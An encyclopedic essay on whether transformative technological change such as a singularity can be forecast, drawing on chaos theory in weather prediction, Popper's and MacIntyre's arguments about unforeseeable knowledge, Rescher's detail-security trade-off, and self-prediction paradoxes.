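# Principled and practical limits on forecasting transformative technological change

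## What counts as a limit on prediction

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict which technologies people will develop, how soon, and with what effects. Much of it concerns modest questions, such as the price of solar panels in five years. The hardest case is transformative technological change, which alters society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some thinkers hold that nobody can forecast a change of that size even in principle, while others think it is only difficult, like forecasting the weather or the stock market. The current debate is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), because machines more intelligent than their makers might invent things faster than people ever have.

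The dispute involves two questions. The first is what anyone can find out now about such a change. The second is what justifies a decision based on a weak forecast, or on none. The answer to the second is not obvious, but governments, firms and private people have to decide things before the facts are in. Answering the first question does not settle the second. People insure their houses without knowing whether there will be a fire, and decision theorists have developed methods for cases in which nobody can trust the probabilities either.

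The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2014), in *What is a singularity?*, sees no reason in principle to believe that the laws of physics, or predictability in general, will break down in the next few decades. She can nonetheless imagine prediction becoming impossible in practice, since she does not see how anybody could predict an AI without already having something more powerful. Both claims could be true, depending on what "in principle" rules out and what one is trying to predict.

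### Three meanings of "singularity"

The event that people say nobody can predict is often called the "singularity", a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by machines more intelligent than people, becomes extremely fast or passes beyond human understanding. Hossenfelder traces the usage to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him and wrote of progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

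In mathematics, an essential singularity has a precise definition, and it defeats extrapolation. Hossenfelder's example is the function exp(−1/x). As x falls to zero from above, the function and all of its derivatives go to zero. Someone with complete local information at zero would extrapolate a flat line, which would be wrong for every positive x. She finds nothing of this kind in the idea of a technological singularity, for which she counts "like 17 different definitions".

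In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, grouped ideas about transformative technological change into three. *Accelerating change*, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the view that technological progress speeds up further progress. Its strong form holds that this follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. An *intelligence explosion*, an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. The *event horizon thesis*, from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, holds that humans cannot predict what follows the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

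Yudkowsky complained that people conflate three theses about the singularity, namely accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The modest versions of these theses support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's curve for computer power to 2099 assumes that prediction is possible beyond the point where Vinge thinks it is impossible, and also assumes a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would disrupt. The meaning of "the singularity is unpredictable" therefore depends on the thesis. The statement is nearly true by definition under the event horizon thesis and false under the strong form of accelerating change.

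### What there is to predict, and how much a forecast claims

A forecast of transformative change can address whether the change will happen, when, by what route, and with what consequences. It is possible to be confident about one of these and not another. For example, a person can be nearly sure that machines will one day do most scientific research and have no idea in which decade. The event horizon thesis is only about the consequences, and assumes that greater-than-human intelligence will arrive.

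Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions that need only better software, those that also need AI to improve chip technology, and those that need AI to improve chip production as well. Training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory, so a forecaster who expects the wrong type will probably get the date wrong too.

Forecasts also differ in how much they specify. An exact forecast names one outcome, such as rain in Oslo at noon on the 14th. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to several outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain and a 30 per cent chance of none. A coarse forecast gives a general feature, such as a rate, a date range or a level of performance, without the details that produce it. A conditional forecast describes what happens if stated conditions hold, without predicting whether they will.

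An argument against one kind of forecast may not apply to others. For example, Judd and Smith (2001) showed in *Indistinguishable States I* that a forecaster with a perfect model of a deterministic system and an infinite record of past observations still cannot work out the system's exact present state if the observations contain any noise, because a whole set of states fits the record equally well. She therefore cannot make an exact forecast. But Judd and Smith also showed how to calculate the probability of each state in the set, which is all she needs for a probabilistic forecast.

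### Principled and practical limits

A principled limit on prediction is one that no better data, theory or computing power available to the predictor could remove. A practical limit comes from missing data, weak theory, cost or lack of time, and somebody could in principle reduce it. There is no sharp boundary between the two, so it helps to sort limits into grades.

The strictest limits are logical, where the forecast would involve a contradiction. Nobody can recite a poem today that no one will compose until tomorrow, because reciting it would mean that somebody had already composed it. Physical limits come from the laws of nature. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for the result of a single measurement, and Hossenfelder cites this as a case where predictability breaks down. A limit is computational when the facts and rules are known but the calculation is too long to carry out.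 The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play, but nobody knows that result because there are far too many possible games for any computer to search. A forecaster who has no sales figures, or only two days to write her report, faces a merely practical limit.

Logical and physical limits apply to every predictor. Computational limits are harder to classify because they depend on who is predicting, which is why the definition includes the words "available to the predictor". A calculation beyond any computer people could ever build is as impossible for them as a logical contradiction, but one beyond this year's computers may be routine in ten years.

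### How a practical limit hardens: the weather

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two almost identical states of it soon grow apart. At first the gap grows exponentially. If the error in the initial measurements is δ₀, the error after a time t is

δ(t) = δ₀ × exp(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast becomes useless once its error passes some tolerable size Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

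T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

When errors grow exponentially, the range of a forecast increases only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate offsets about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which extends the forecast by about twenty days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another twenty. To see a whole extra year ahead, forecasters would have to shrink their errors by a factor of about 10⁵⁵, and the atmosphere contains only about 10⁴⁴ molecules. The obstacles to gaining the first twenty days are money and engineering, but they gradually give way to physical limits somewhere on the way to a year.

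In this picture, though, forecasters could still predict as far ahead as they liked if the initial error were small enough. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who had brought chaos into weather forecasting a few years earlier, argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that this is not true of the atmosphere. Two slightly different states of the atmosphere, he proposed, will within a finite time differ as much as two states picked at random, and making the initial difference smaller does not extend that time. In his model, forecasters could predict motions on the scale of a cumulus cloud about an hour ahead, weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

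The reason is that small-scale errors grow faster. Lorenz reckoned that errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double every three days or so, errors in the clouds inside it sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds sooner still. The small errors then spread upward and spoil the large pattern. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, does the arithmetic for a weather model that is good for seven days. The model divides the air into boxes and treats each box as uniform. Halve the width of the boxes, and if errors at the newly visible scale double twice as fast, the gain is half of seven days. Halve them again and the gain is a quarter. With infinitely many halvings the horizon is

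7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) states more generally that the horizon is finite if the growth rate rises fast enough as the error shrinks. If the growth rate is aδ^(−σ), where δ is the error and a and σ are positive, then dδ/dt = aδ^(1−σ). As the initial error goes to zero, the time the error takes to reach Δ approaches the finite value Δ^σ/(aσ). With a constant growth rate, that time grows without limit.

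On the account in *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019), Lorenz's barrier to forecasting two-dimensional flow is, strictly speaking, a practical limit, though one that nobody has any prospect of lifting. Mathematicians have proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for a viscous fluid, a forecast in two dimensions stays good for as long as one likes if the initial error is small enough. Leung and colleagues reconcile this proof with Lorenz's result by pointing to the smallest scales, where viscosity smooths out the motion. A model that does not resolve those scales has a finite barrier, provided that the energy of the flow falls off slowly enough towards small scales. Resolving them would remove the barrier, but Leung and colleagues regard this as practically impossible.

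The mathematics is harder for the real atmosphere, which has three dimensions. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, left the theoretical question open, but judged that simulations and actual forecasts support the barrier for errors that are small compared with a weather system but still large compared with the scales where viscosity acts. Ten years later Palmer wrote that no one knew whether the barrier was a rigorous property of the equations. Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026), in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, searched 1,000 seconds of air speed data from a wind tunnel probe for moments that nearly matched, then followed the matches as they diverged. The error grew exponentially, then entered the slower stage in which, according to turbulence theory, its size no longer depends on the initial error,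 and finally levelled off. This gives the barrier some laboratory support, though data from one probe in a wind tunnel are limited evidence about the atmosphere.

The two-week figure is now in dispute. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted its starting state until its forecast matched the weather that followed. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and in a smaller set with longer adjustment, the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. They infer that the atmosphere is probably at least that predictable at large scales. But they had to know the outcome to find the starting state, so nobody can yet forecast this way. When they fed the same starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent,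 against 62 per cent in GraphCast, so some of the adjustment compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. AI weather models learn from data that leave out small, fast motions, so they lack the rapid error growth that Lorenz described. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward a day at a time has skill for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that steps an hour at a time, which behaves more like a physics-based model in that small errors grow fast. A 30-day match inside a smoothed model may therefore reflect the model rather than the atmosphere.

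The same results are a reason not to announce limits too confidently. An older estimate put the records needed to forecast from past weather alone at about 10³⁰ years. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The estimate assumed that forecasting meant searching the past for a near-exact match to today's weather, whereas a neural network fits a smooth rule. The large-scale pattern, which is most of what people want from a forecast, is also easier to learn when the fine detail is missing.

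### An eclipse, next month's weather and an invention

Astronomers publish the dates of eclipses centuries ahead. The planets' orbits are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to grow large, so the limit on prediction is much further ahead than anyone needs to forecast.

Lorenz wrote in 1982 that if forecast errors doubled about every four days, the observations then available should allow reasonably good one-week weather forecasts but put one-month forecasts "out of the question". That limit applies to exact forecasts of particular days, and coarser forecasts can reach further ahead. By 2013 ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, could predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical wind and rain, about 27 days ahead, and it can predict monthly averages of the sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead. Probabilistic forecasts also remain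 possible. Palmer explains that forecasters run some 50 simulations from slightly different starting states and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the results. Relief agencies set a threshold in advance and send food and medicine when the probability of an extreme event passes it, even though the event may not happen.

A theory may guarantee that prediction will eventually fail without establishing how soon. Lorenz (1975) noted that in meteorology, the theory that guarantees the decay of predictability does not specify its rate, and that meteorologists got their first idea of the rate by running models.

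Forecasters have no such model for an invention. A weather forecaster knows which quantities describe the air and has equations for them, but she cannot measure them well enough. A forecaster in 1850 had no quantity that represented the transistor, and far better instruments would not have given him one. He therefore had no initial error to reduce and no known rate at which it would grow. He might still have made a coarse forecast, such as that messages would travel faster and cost less, since that requires no knowledge of the device. Karl Popper thought that an exact forecast of the invention was logically impossible.

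## The argument that future knowledge cannot be foreseen

Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, had political reasons for attacking the prediction of history. He was briefly a Marxist in his youth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was appalled in the 1920s that Austrian Marxists in effect welcomed fascism, which they saw as a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism. He used the term "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws that scientists can use to predict its next stages.

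### Popper's five statements

Popper had worked out the main arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935, and thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In a preface of 1957 he claimed to have refuted it since then, "for strictly logical reasons". The refutation, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes from the preface, consists of five statements. In paraphrase:

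1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. There can be no scientific theory of historical development that would support predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. The basic aim of historicists is therefore mistaken, and historicism collapses.

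The argument depends almost entirely on the second statement. Popper supports it by arguing that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Suppose that a forecaster in 2026 writes out, with good grounds, the theory that physicists will discover in 2050. Physicists then have the theory in 2026, so nobody can discover it in 2050. Predicting the discovery in this way therefore involves a contradiction, which would make this a principled limit of the strictest kind.

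Popper admitted that this was not a formal proof. In 1982 he separately published a formal proof that no predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. His general view of science also supports the second statement. He held that no procedure leads from observations to theories, and that scientists have to guess a theory first and test it afterwards. With such a procedure, a forecaster might estimate future observations and derive the theory from them early, but without one she has to think of the theory herself.

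*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the step from the first two statements to the third with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who predicted that population would outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the science of his day and could not know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

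Popper limited his conclusion in the same preface. Economists can still test a theory by making conditional forecasts, which predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. McDonough's example is a forecast that particular tax cuts will produce growth of 2 to 3 per cent over the next year, barring catastrophes. Popper claimed to rule out the prediction of historical developments only in so far as new knowledge might affect them. The third statement in the list, the one people usually quote, lacks this qualification.

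### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre adopted Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) and gave it its best-known illustration. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, hub, spokes and axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because he has just invented it by describing it.

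MacIntyre's example is about concepts, whereas Popper wrote about knowledge. Someone who already has carts can predict a bigger cart by extending a concept they have. They cannot predict a radically new concept this way, because anyone who could describe it would already have it.

MacIntyre named three other sources of unpredictability. People who have not yet made up their minds cannot predict their own decisions, or anything that depends on those decisions. Social life also resembles a game in which the players gain by concealing their plans and misleading each other. And small accidents, such as a commander's illness on the day of a battle, can have large effects. Better information, such as a spy's report on an opponent's plans or a doctor's report on a commander's health, would reduce some of this uncertainty, but it would not help the man in the Stone Age. MacIntyre still thought some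 of social life is predictable, since people keep to timetables and catch more colds in winter.

Some years earlier, MacIntyre had drawn a harsher conclusion about social science. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), he argued that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social affairs lack, so attempts to explain them scientifically are bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, pointed out that this view would make social science impossible, and rejected it. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the paper but thought its case could be made without appealing to unpredictability. Taylor attributed the unpredictability of many human events to self-interpretation, in which people's understanding of what they are doing helps make the event what it is. For instance, workers who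 stay home on the same day are on strike only if they understand what they are doing as a strike. Nobody could have explicitly predicted a strike before people had the concept, just as nobody could have predicted the wheel without the concept of a wheel.

Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, accepts the old positivist demand that a claim must survive tests of its predictions before it counts as scientific knowledge. If he is right, any limit on prediction in social science also limits what social scientists can know. Someone who values explanations of the past even when they yield no predictions can accept Popper's second statement with less regret.

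### Questions that nobody could yet ask

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher extended the limit to questions as well as answers. The ancients could not have wondered whether a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, because they had neither concept. They would not have understood the half-life of californium even if somebody had told them about it. Aristotle would have had to learn science from the ground up to understand any modern genetics. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could at least describe a wheel, but the people in Rescher's examples lacked the concepts to describe the later discoveries.

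Research also raises questions that researchers did not set out to answer. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture of the disease. They fell ill but recovered, and when he later injected them with a fresh culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. He then began to investigate why. A forecaster who knew all of Pasteur's original aims would not have found protection by weakened germs among them.

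Rescher does not think that the whole of future knowledge is hidden. People will go on knowing that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and at least roughly what the speed of sound is. Forecasts about the rest face a trade-off between detail and security. Someone who looks at a tree may estimate that it is about 25 feet high. She is quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, virtually certain that it is between 15 and 35, and completely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. If s stands for the security of a claim and d for its detail, the trade-off has the form

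s × d ≤ c

where c is a constant. Nobody has units for s and d, so this is only a way of writing the idea down. It is an upper bound, which means that a bad forecast can be both vague and wrong. It also holds only while the evidence stays the same. A tape measure would improve both the detail and the security of the estimate, and weather forecasts have become both more detailed and more reliable since 1950. For a future discovery, Rescher's point is that no tape measure exists. We can be confident that future science will predict and control things better than ours does, but we cannot say how.

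He adds that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is, because surprise is part of what makes it important. That depends partly on the definition of importance. If importance means effect on people's lives, then powered flight and the polio vaccine were important, and people had been trying to develop both for years.

Rescher's argument also applies to sceptics. In a passage that Today in Science History's *Nicholas Rescher* reproduces, he argues that if nobody can predict in detail what future science will accomplish, nobody can predict in detail what it will not accomplish either. The physicist Robert Millikan made a mistake of this sort. When the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, Millikan replied that any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap was highly improbable. Rescher tells the story to show how badly even the best-qualified people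 forecast science. Millikan did forecast badly, but Soddy was right before anybody had discovered nuclear fission. He forecast roughly what the energy might do without knowing the physics that would release it.

### Predicting a discovery without making it

MacIntyre's forecaster could have avoided his difficulty by predicting what the invention would do without saying what it was. He could have predicted, for example, that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. His friend could check that prediction ten years later, and somebody would still have to work out the invention itself. Rescher accepts this kind of prediction. He sees no inherent problem in predicting *that* people will make a certain discovery, and denies only that anyone can say beforehand what it will consist of. Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger defended social prediction along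 similar lines in 1975. According to Macdonald's *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), they emphasised the type of future knowledge in question.

Someone can predict that a problem will be solved without being able to predict the solution. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem in about 1637, and for over 350 years nobody could prove it. A mathematician in 1900 could have understood the theorem and correctly predicted that somebody would one day prove it. She could not have described the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, because it depends on mathematics that other people developed during the twentieth century.

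MacIntyre and Popper describe different obstacles that are easy to confuse. MacIntyre's is the need to frame a concept, which disappears once somebody has framed it, as Fermat did with his theorem and Soddy with the atomic bomb. Even then, nobody yet knows whether the idea is true or will work. Popper's contradiction applies to *knowing* this in advance, but a forecaster need not claim to know it. She can give it a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) of, say, 70 per cent. Popper himself regarded even established theories as conjectures that had so far survived their tests, so he had little ground to object that a forecast is only a guess.

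Describing an invention by its function works less well when nobody has a concept of the function. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes Rescher's example of the ancient Romans, who had never thought of electronic computers and so could not predict their impact. A Roman could have predicted faster messages, which Romans already wanted, but not genome sequencing, which corresponds to nothing he wanted or wondered about. Coarse forecasts therefore do best with inventions that satisfy an old want, and miss those that arrive at the same time as the want for them. The physicist David Deutsch and the biologist Stuart Kauffman go further and deny that one can sensibly assign probabilities to such inventions.

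In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, David Gordon attacks the second statement more directly. He thinks that Popper has defined future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and do not have now. This definition implies that nobody has future knowledge now, but not that there is any, or that nobody can predict what people will accept as knowledge in a hundred years. Anything predicted correctly would no longer count as "future knowledge". Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the right answer to a question while not knowing the right answer to it. That tautology does not establish that the exam contains any questions the students cannot answer.

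The comparison is a little unfair to Popper, who stated his assumption openly when he wrote "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge". But logic alone cannot establish that assumption, because it concerns a fact about the world. Gordon himself would bet that people in the future will know a great deal that nobody now anticipates, because this has happened so often in the past. The second statement therefore combines a tautology with a very well-supported generalisation from history. That is good reason to believe it, but it falls short of the strictly logical reasons Popper claimed.

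### What an outsider can know

Whether Popper's contradiction arises depends on who "we" are. A teacher who can already state Pythagoras's theorem can predict in September that her pupils will know it by June. There is no contradiction because the theorem is new only to the pupils.

The same thing can happen at the frontier of research. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised an encryption method in which people publish one key and keep another private. GCHQ kept the method secret. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who knew nothing of Cocks's work, devised essentially the same method in 1977 and published it. In 1975, someone at GCHQ who knew of Cocks's work could have predicted the academic discovery down to the equations, but anyone outside the agency would have had to make the discovery themselves to predict it in that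 detail.

No such outsider exists for a discovery that is new to everybody. A forecaster might try to create one by simulation, a method that Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, defends in other cases. One of his examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which two types of agent live on a grid and each moves if too many of its neighbours (over 70 per cent, say) are of the other type. From a random start, the agents end up in separate neighbourhoods. The final pattern can be found only by running the model step by step, but a computer can do this faster than real people move house, and Lohse sees no reason to deny that this is prediction.

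Suppose someone simulates an inventor in enough detail to find out what she will invent. If the simulation works, it produces the design before she has thought of it, so the forecaster has made the discovery early. A simulation that left out the content of her thinking would need less computation and might still show roughly how long such people take, or how often they succeed. Simulation therefore allows forecasts about the process of discovery, but forecasting the result still requires making the discovery.

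The argument has another gap. McDonough notes that Popper's first statement is about human knowledge in general, while the second is about scientific knowledge. Much of the knowledge that affects history is neither scientific nor new to everyone. For example, a general learns where the enemy army is, or voters learn that a minister has taken bribes. Somebody else usually knew already and might have predicted what would happen once the news got out.

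### How much of history is unpredictable

The step to the third statement is the weakest in the argument, at least if one reads that statement without Popper's qualification. From the premise that unpredictable discoveries influence history, it follows that nobody can predict all of history. It does not follow that nobody can predict any of it. Gordon makes this point about Marxism. Even if Popper is right that the whole course of history is beyond prediction, the end of capitalism could be one of the things that people can foresee. (Gordon does not think that it is.)

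Some features of the future depend little on what people discover. Everyone who will be over 50 in 2070 is already alive. A new medicine or weapon could change how many of them survive, but no discovery can add anyone to the group. Other features would be much the same under many different discoveries. The blogger vmasrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, predicted that Brett Hall, a defender of Popper's position, would either rebut his argument or publicly change his mind. Hall would create some new knowledge in replying, but the prediction covered both likely results. It was secure because it was not very detailed, as Rescher's trade-off would suggest.

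Malthus did allow for some growth of knowledge. He accepted that farmers would produce more food, but assumed that output could at best rise by equal steps while population multiplied. This was in effect a forecast about agricultural science, and it was too low. His failure supports Rescher's warning against setting limits to future science more than it supports the view that nobody can say anything about its effects. A contemporary who predicted only that harvests would keep rising, perhaps faster than Malthus allowed, would have been right.

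Defenders of large historical theories sometimes protect them with a condition. Macdonald discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's version of Marxism, which holds that societies tend to develop their powers of production in normal conditions. If a meteor destroyed mankind, that would not refute the theory, because conditions would not be normal. It is reasonable to exclude meteors this way, but much less reasonable to exclude unforeseen discoveries, because they happen all the time. Popper allowed conditional forecasts, but a forecast for 2070 that holds only if nobody discovers anything important before then would be of little use.

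Philosophers disagree about how much of the argument survives. Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 paper whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. Anders Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, holds that the critique goes too far, and looks for ways to study the long-range future that evidence could still falsify. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the Growth of Knowledge*, reconstructs the argument and defends it against some of its critics, but concludes that it rests on a weak form of historicism itself. One reason to think so is that Popper can conclude that the future will be unpredictable only if he assumes that knowledge will keep growing and keep changing history. Those assumptions are themselves forecasts about the course of history, though very coarse ones.

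### A spaceship on paper in 1903

Crewed spaceflight is a useful test because much of the relevant knowledge existed long before anybody could use it. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published a theory of space travel by rocket. A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. If it throws out a small mass of burnt fuel at speed u, its own momentum rises by the same amount as the exhaust carries away, and adding up these gains as the rocket gets lighter gives

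v = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where v is the total gain in speed, m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the mass when the fuel has run out. To reach orbit, a rocket needs a v of about 9.4 kilometres per second, if one includes what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Tsiolkovsky proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which in a good modern engine gives a u of about 4.5. The ratio m₀/m₁ then comes to about 8, so seven eighths of the rocket at launch must be fuel and oxygen. This is demanding, but nothing in physics forbids it.

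Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, 58 years later. Popper's second statement does not count against a forecast of his flight, because the central idea was already known. A reader of Tsiolkovsky could have been quite sure of the conditional forecast that a rocket with a particular exhaust speed and amount of fuel would reach orbit if engineers built it. He could also have predicted, with less confidence, that somebody would eventually build one.

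He would have been less accurate about how people would reach space. Gagarin's rocket burned kerosene instead of hydrogen. Engineers long assumed that a vehicle returning from space should have a sharp nose, until H. Julian Allen found in the early 1950s that a blunt one keeps most of the heat away from the vehicle. Nobody could have included that finding in a 1903 forecast without first discovering it.

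The date would not have been easy to predict either, for a reason that had little to do with rocketry. The Soviet Union developed Gagarin's rocket from a missile, which was so powerful because its designers expected it to carry a very heavy nuclear warhead. In 1903 nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. So a discovery in another field, which no rocket theorist could have foreseen, helped determine when people went into space. Popper's argument does apply to dates, though indirectly, and it applies more strongly the more the work relies on money and motives that new knowledge can change.

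### The same test for a singularity

People already have the concept of greater-than-human machine intelligence. In 1965, I. J. Good described it by its function, without needing a design, as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. A forecaster can therefore assign a probability to someone building such a machine without contradicting herself, as she could about Fermat's Last Theorem before its proof was published in 1995. Popper's argument does not show that anyone will build one, and on Rescher's principle it also gives no support to those who are sure that no one will.

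The date is harder to predict, because it may depend on discoveries that nobody has made. Rescher compares this with mining. Geologists can estimate how much gold is left to find because they know the size of the Earth, but nobody can estimate how much knowledge is left to find, because nobody can survey what lies outside present knowledge. A forecaster who thinks that existing methods will suffice with more computing power is roughly in the position of Tsiolkovsky's reader, and has to consider mostly engineering and funding. A forecaster who thinks that a new concept is missing cannot count the remaining steps, but can still get a wide range of dates from how long researchers have taken over comparable problems. Much of the disagreement about dates is about which of these two forecasters is right, and neither Popper nor MacIntyre helps settle that.

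The argument applies most strongly to forecasts of how a technology will be achieved. If the decisive step is a new idea, nobody can describe it in advance, because describing it would mean already having it. This also limits forecasts of when the technology will arrive, since the date depends partly on how it is achieved.

The argument also applies strongly to the consequences, because such machines would mainly produce discoveries. Nobody can list these discoveries now, for the same reason that nobody in 1850 could have listed the transistor. This doesn't establish the event horizon thesis, since coarse and conditional forecasts remain possible here too. For example, whatever the machines invent will need energy, and if they invent cheaper ways of making something, people will probably use more of it.

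Popper's argument applies equally to discoveries by machines and by people, so the contents of future human science cannot be predicted either. A singularity would differ in the pace of discovery. Suppose a detailed forecast about industry usually lasts twenty years before an unforeseen discovery upsets it. If discoveries were made and adopted by industry ten times as fast, the same forecast would last two years.

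## Forecasters who are part of what they forecast

An astronomer can leave herself out of the calculation when she predicts an eclipse, because her prediction does not affect the Moon. A chemist who predicts what her own laboratory will find next year is part of the system she is predicting, so she has to predict her own work. If she publishes the forecast, she also has to predict how rivals and investors will respond to it.

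### A calculator that has to predict itself

Popper's formal proof in *The Open Universe* (1982) concerns self-prediction. He was arguing against the idea that a scientist inside the world could calculate any future event from the laws of nature and a good enough description of the present. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* notes that he credited the technique to a "personal communication received about 1950" from Alan Turing, the mathematician who founded the theory of computation.

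In simplified form, the proof runs as follows. At noon, somebody asks a calculating machine for a complete description of its own state at one o'clock. The machine first has to describe its state at noon, since every prediction needs initial conditions. Suppose this takes a minutes. It then has to work out everything it will do between noon and one, including the calculations for this very prediction. If describing a step takes at least as long as performing it, then describing T minutes of its own activity takes at least T minutes, and the whole prediction takes at least

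a + T

minutes. With a = 5 and T = 60, the machine finishes at five past one at the earliest. A faster machine does no better, because it performs more steps between noon and one and has to describe them all. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has the same trouble with his autobiography. After a year of writing he has only covered the first day of his life.

The proof assumes that the predictor works step by step, that each step takes time, and that the description must be complete. It also assumes that the machine has no shortcuts, which is not always true. A machine that will sit idle until one o'clock can immediately predict its state up to then, and some short programs print their own complete text. So the proof shows that a machine cannot work through its own steps to predict a state before reaching it, but it does not rule out every shortcut.

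An argument that Turing published in 1936 deals with shortcuts in general. Suppose one program could determine whether any given program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The first program would be wrong about the second, so no program can do this for all programs.

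Both arguments allow coarse forecasts. A woman cannot list the thoughts she will have in the next hour, but she can predict that she will eat lunch. Popper's proof also allows prediction from outside. A second, faster machine could finish a prediction of the first by ten past twelve, as long as the first machine does not respond to it. Popper thought his result supported indeterminism, the view that the present does not fix the future, but the machine in the proof could be entirely deterministic and still fail to predict itself.

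### A device that does the opposite

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) accept that an observer outside a deterministic universe could predict it, but argue that a predictor embedded in it could not fully do so.

Rummens and Cuypers are not satisfied with the three arguments Popper offered in a 1950 paper. Two depend on a predictor's difficulty in describing itself or storing enough information about itself. In the third, a computer must predict whether it will later be able to answer a mathematical question about its own consistency, which the logician Kurt Gödel had shown to be undecidable. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that prints an error message whenever it is given a mathematical question, and that this computer could easily predict the error message.

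Their own argument gives the predictor unlimited memory, perfect measurements and as much computing power as it needs. At a fixed time it has to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper. A second system then reads the slip and chooses 0 or 1 itself, and its makers have built it always to choose the other number. If P is the prediction and A is the action, the predictor needs P = A, but the second system ensures that A = not-P. The predictor therefore has to solve

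P = not-P

which has no solution. The second system needs no free will, and a programmer could write it in a few lines. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses such a device against the intelligence imagined by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knows the position and momentum of every particle and can therefore predict everything.

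The predictor can know what the second system will do and still be unable to announce it correctly. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it finds no solution. Everybody who knows this, including the predictor, then knows that the second system will choose 1. But if the predictor wrote 1, the system would choose 0. The predictor could be right every time if it hid its prediction from the second system, so the paradox limits the announcement of a prediction to a system that will react to it. Popper's proof has no such exception, because a machine cannot hide its calculations from itself.

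### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert, then at NASA, gives the most general treatment in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He calls Popper's version informal and parts of it "formally meaningless", and replaces it with a definition that covers prediction, observation and memory.

Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, on U. For a history u, X(u) is the device's setup, including the question it is asked, and Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity might take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does the quantity have this value?"

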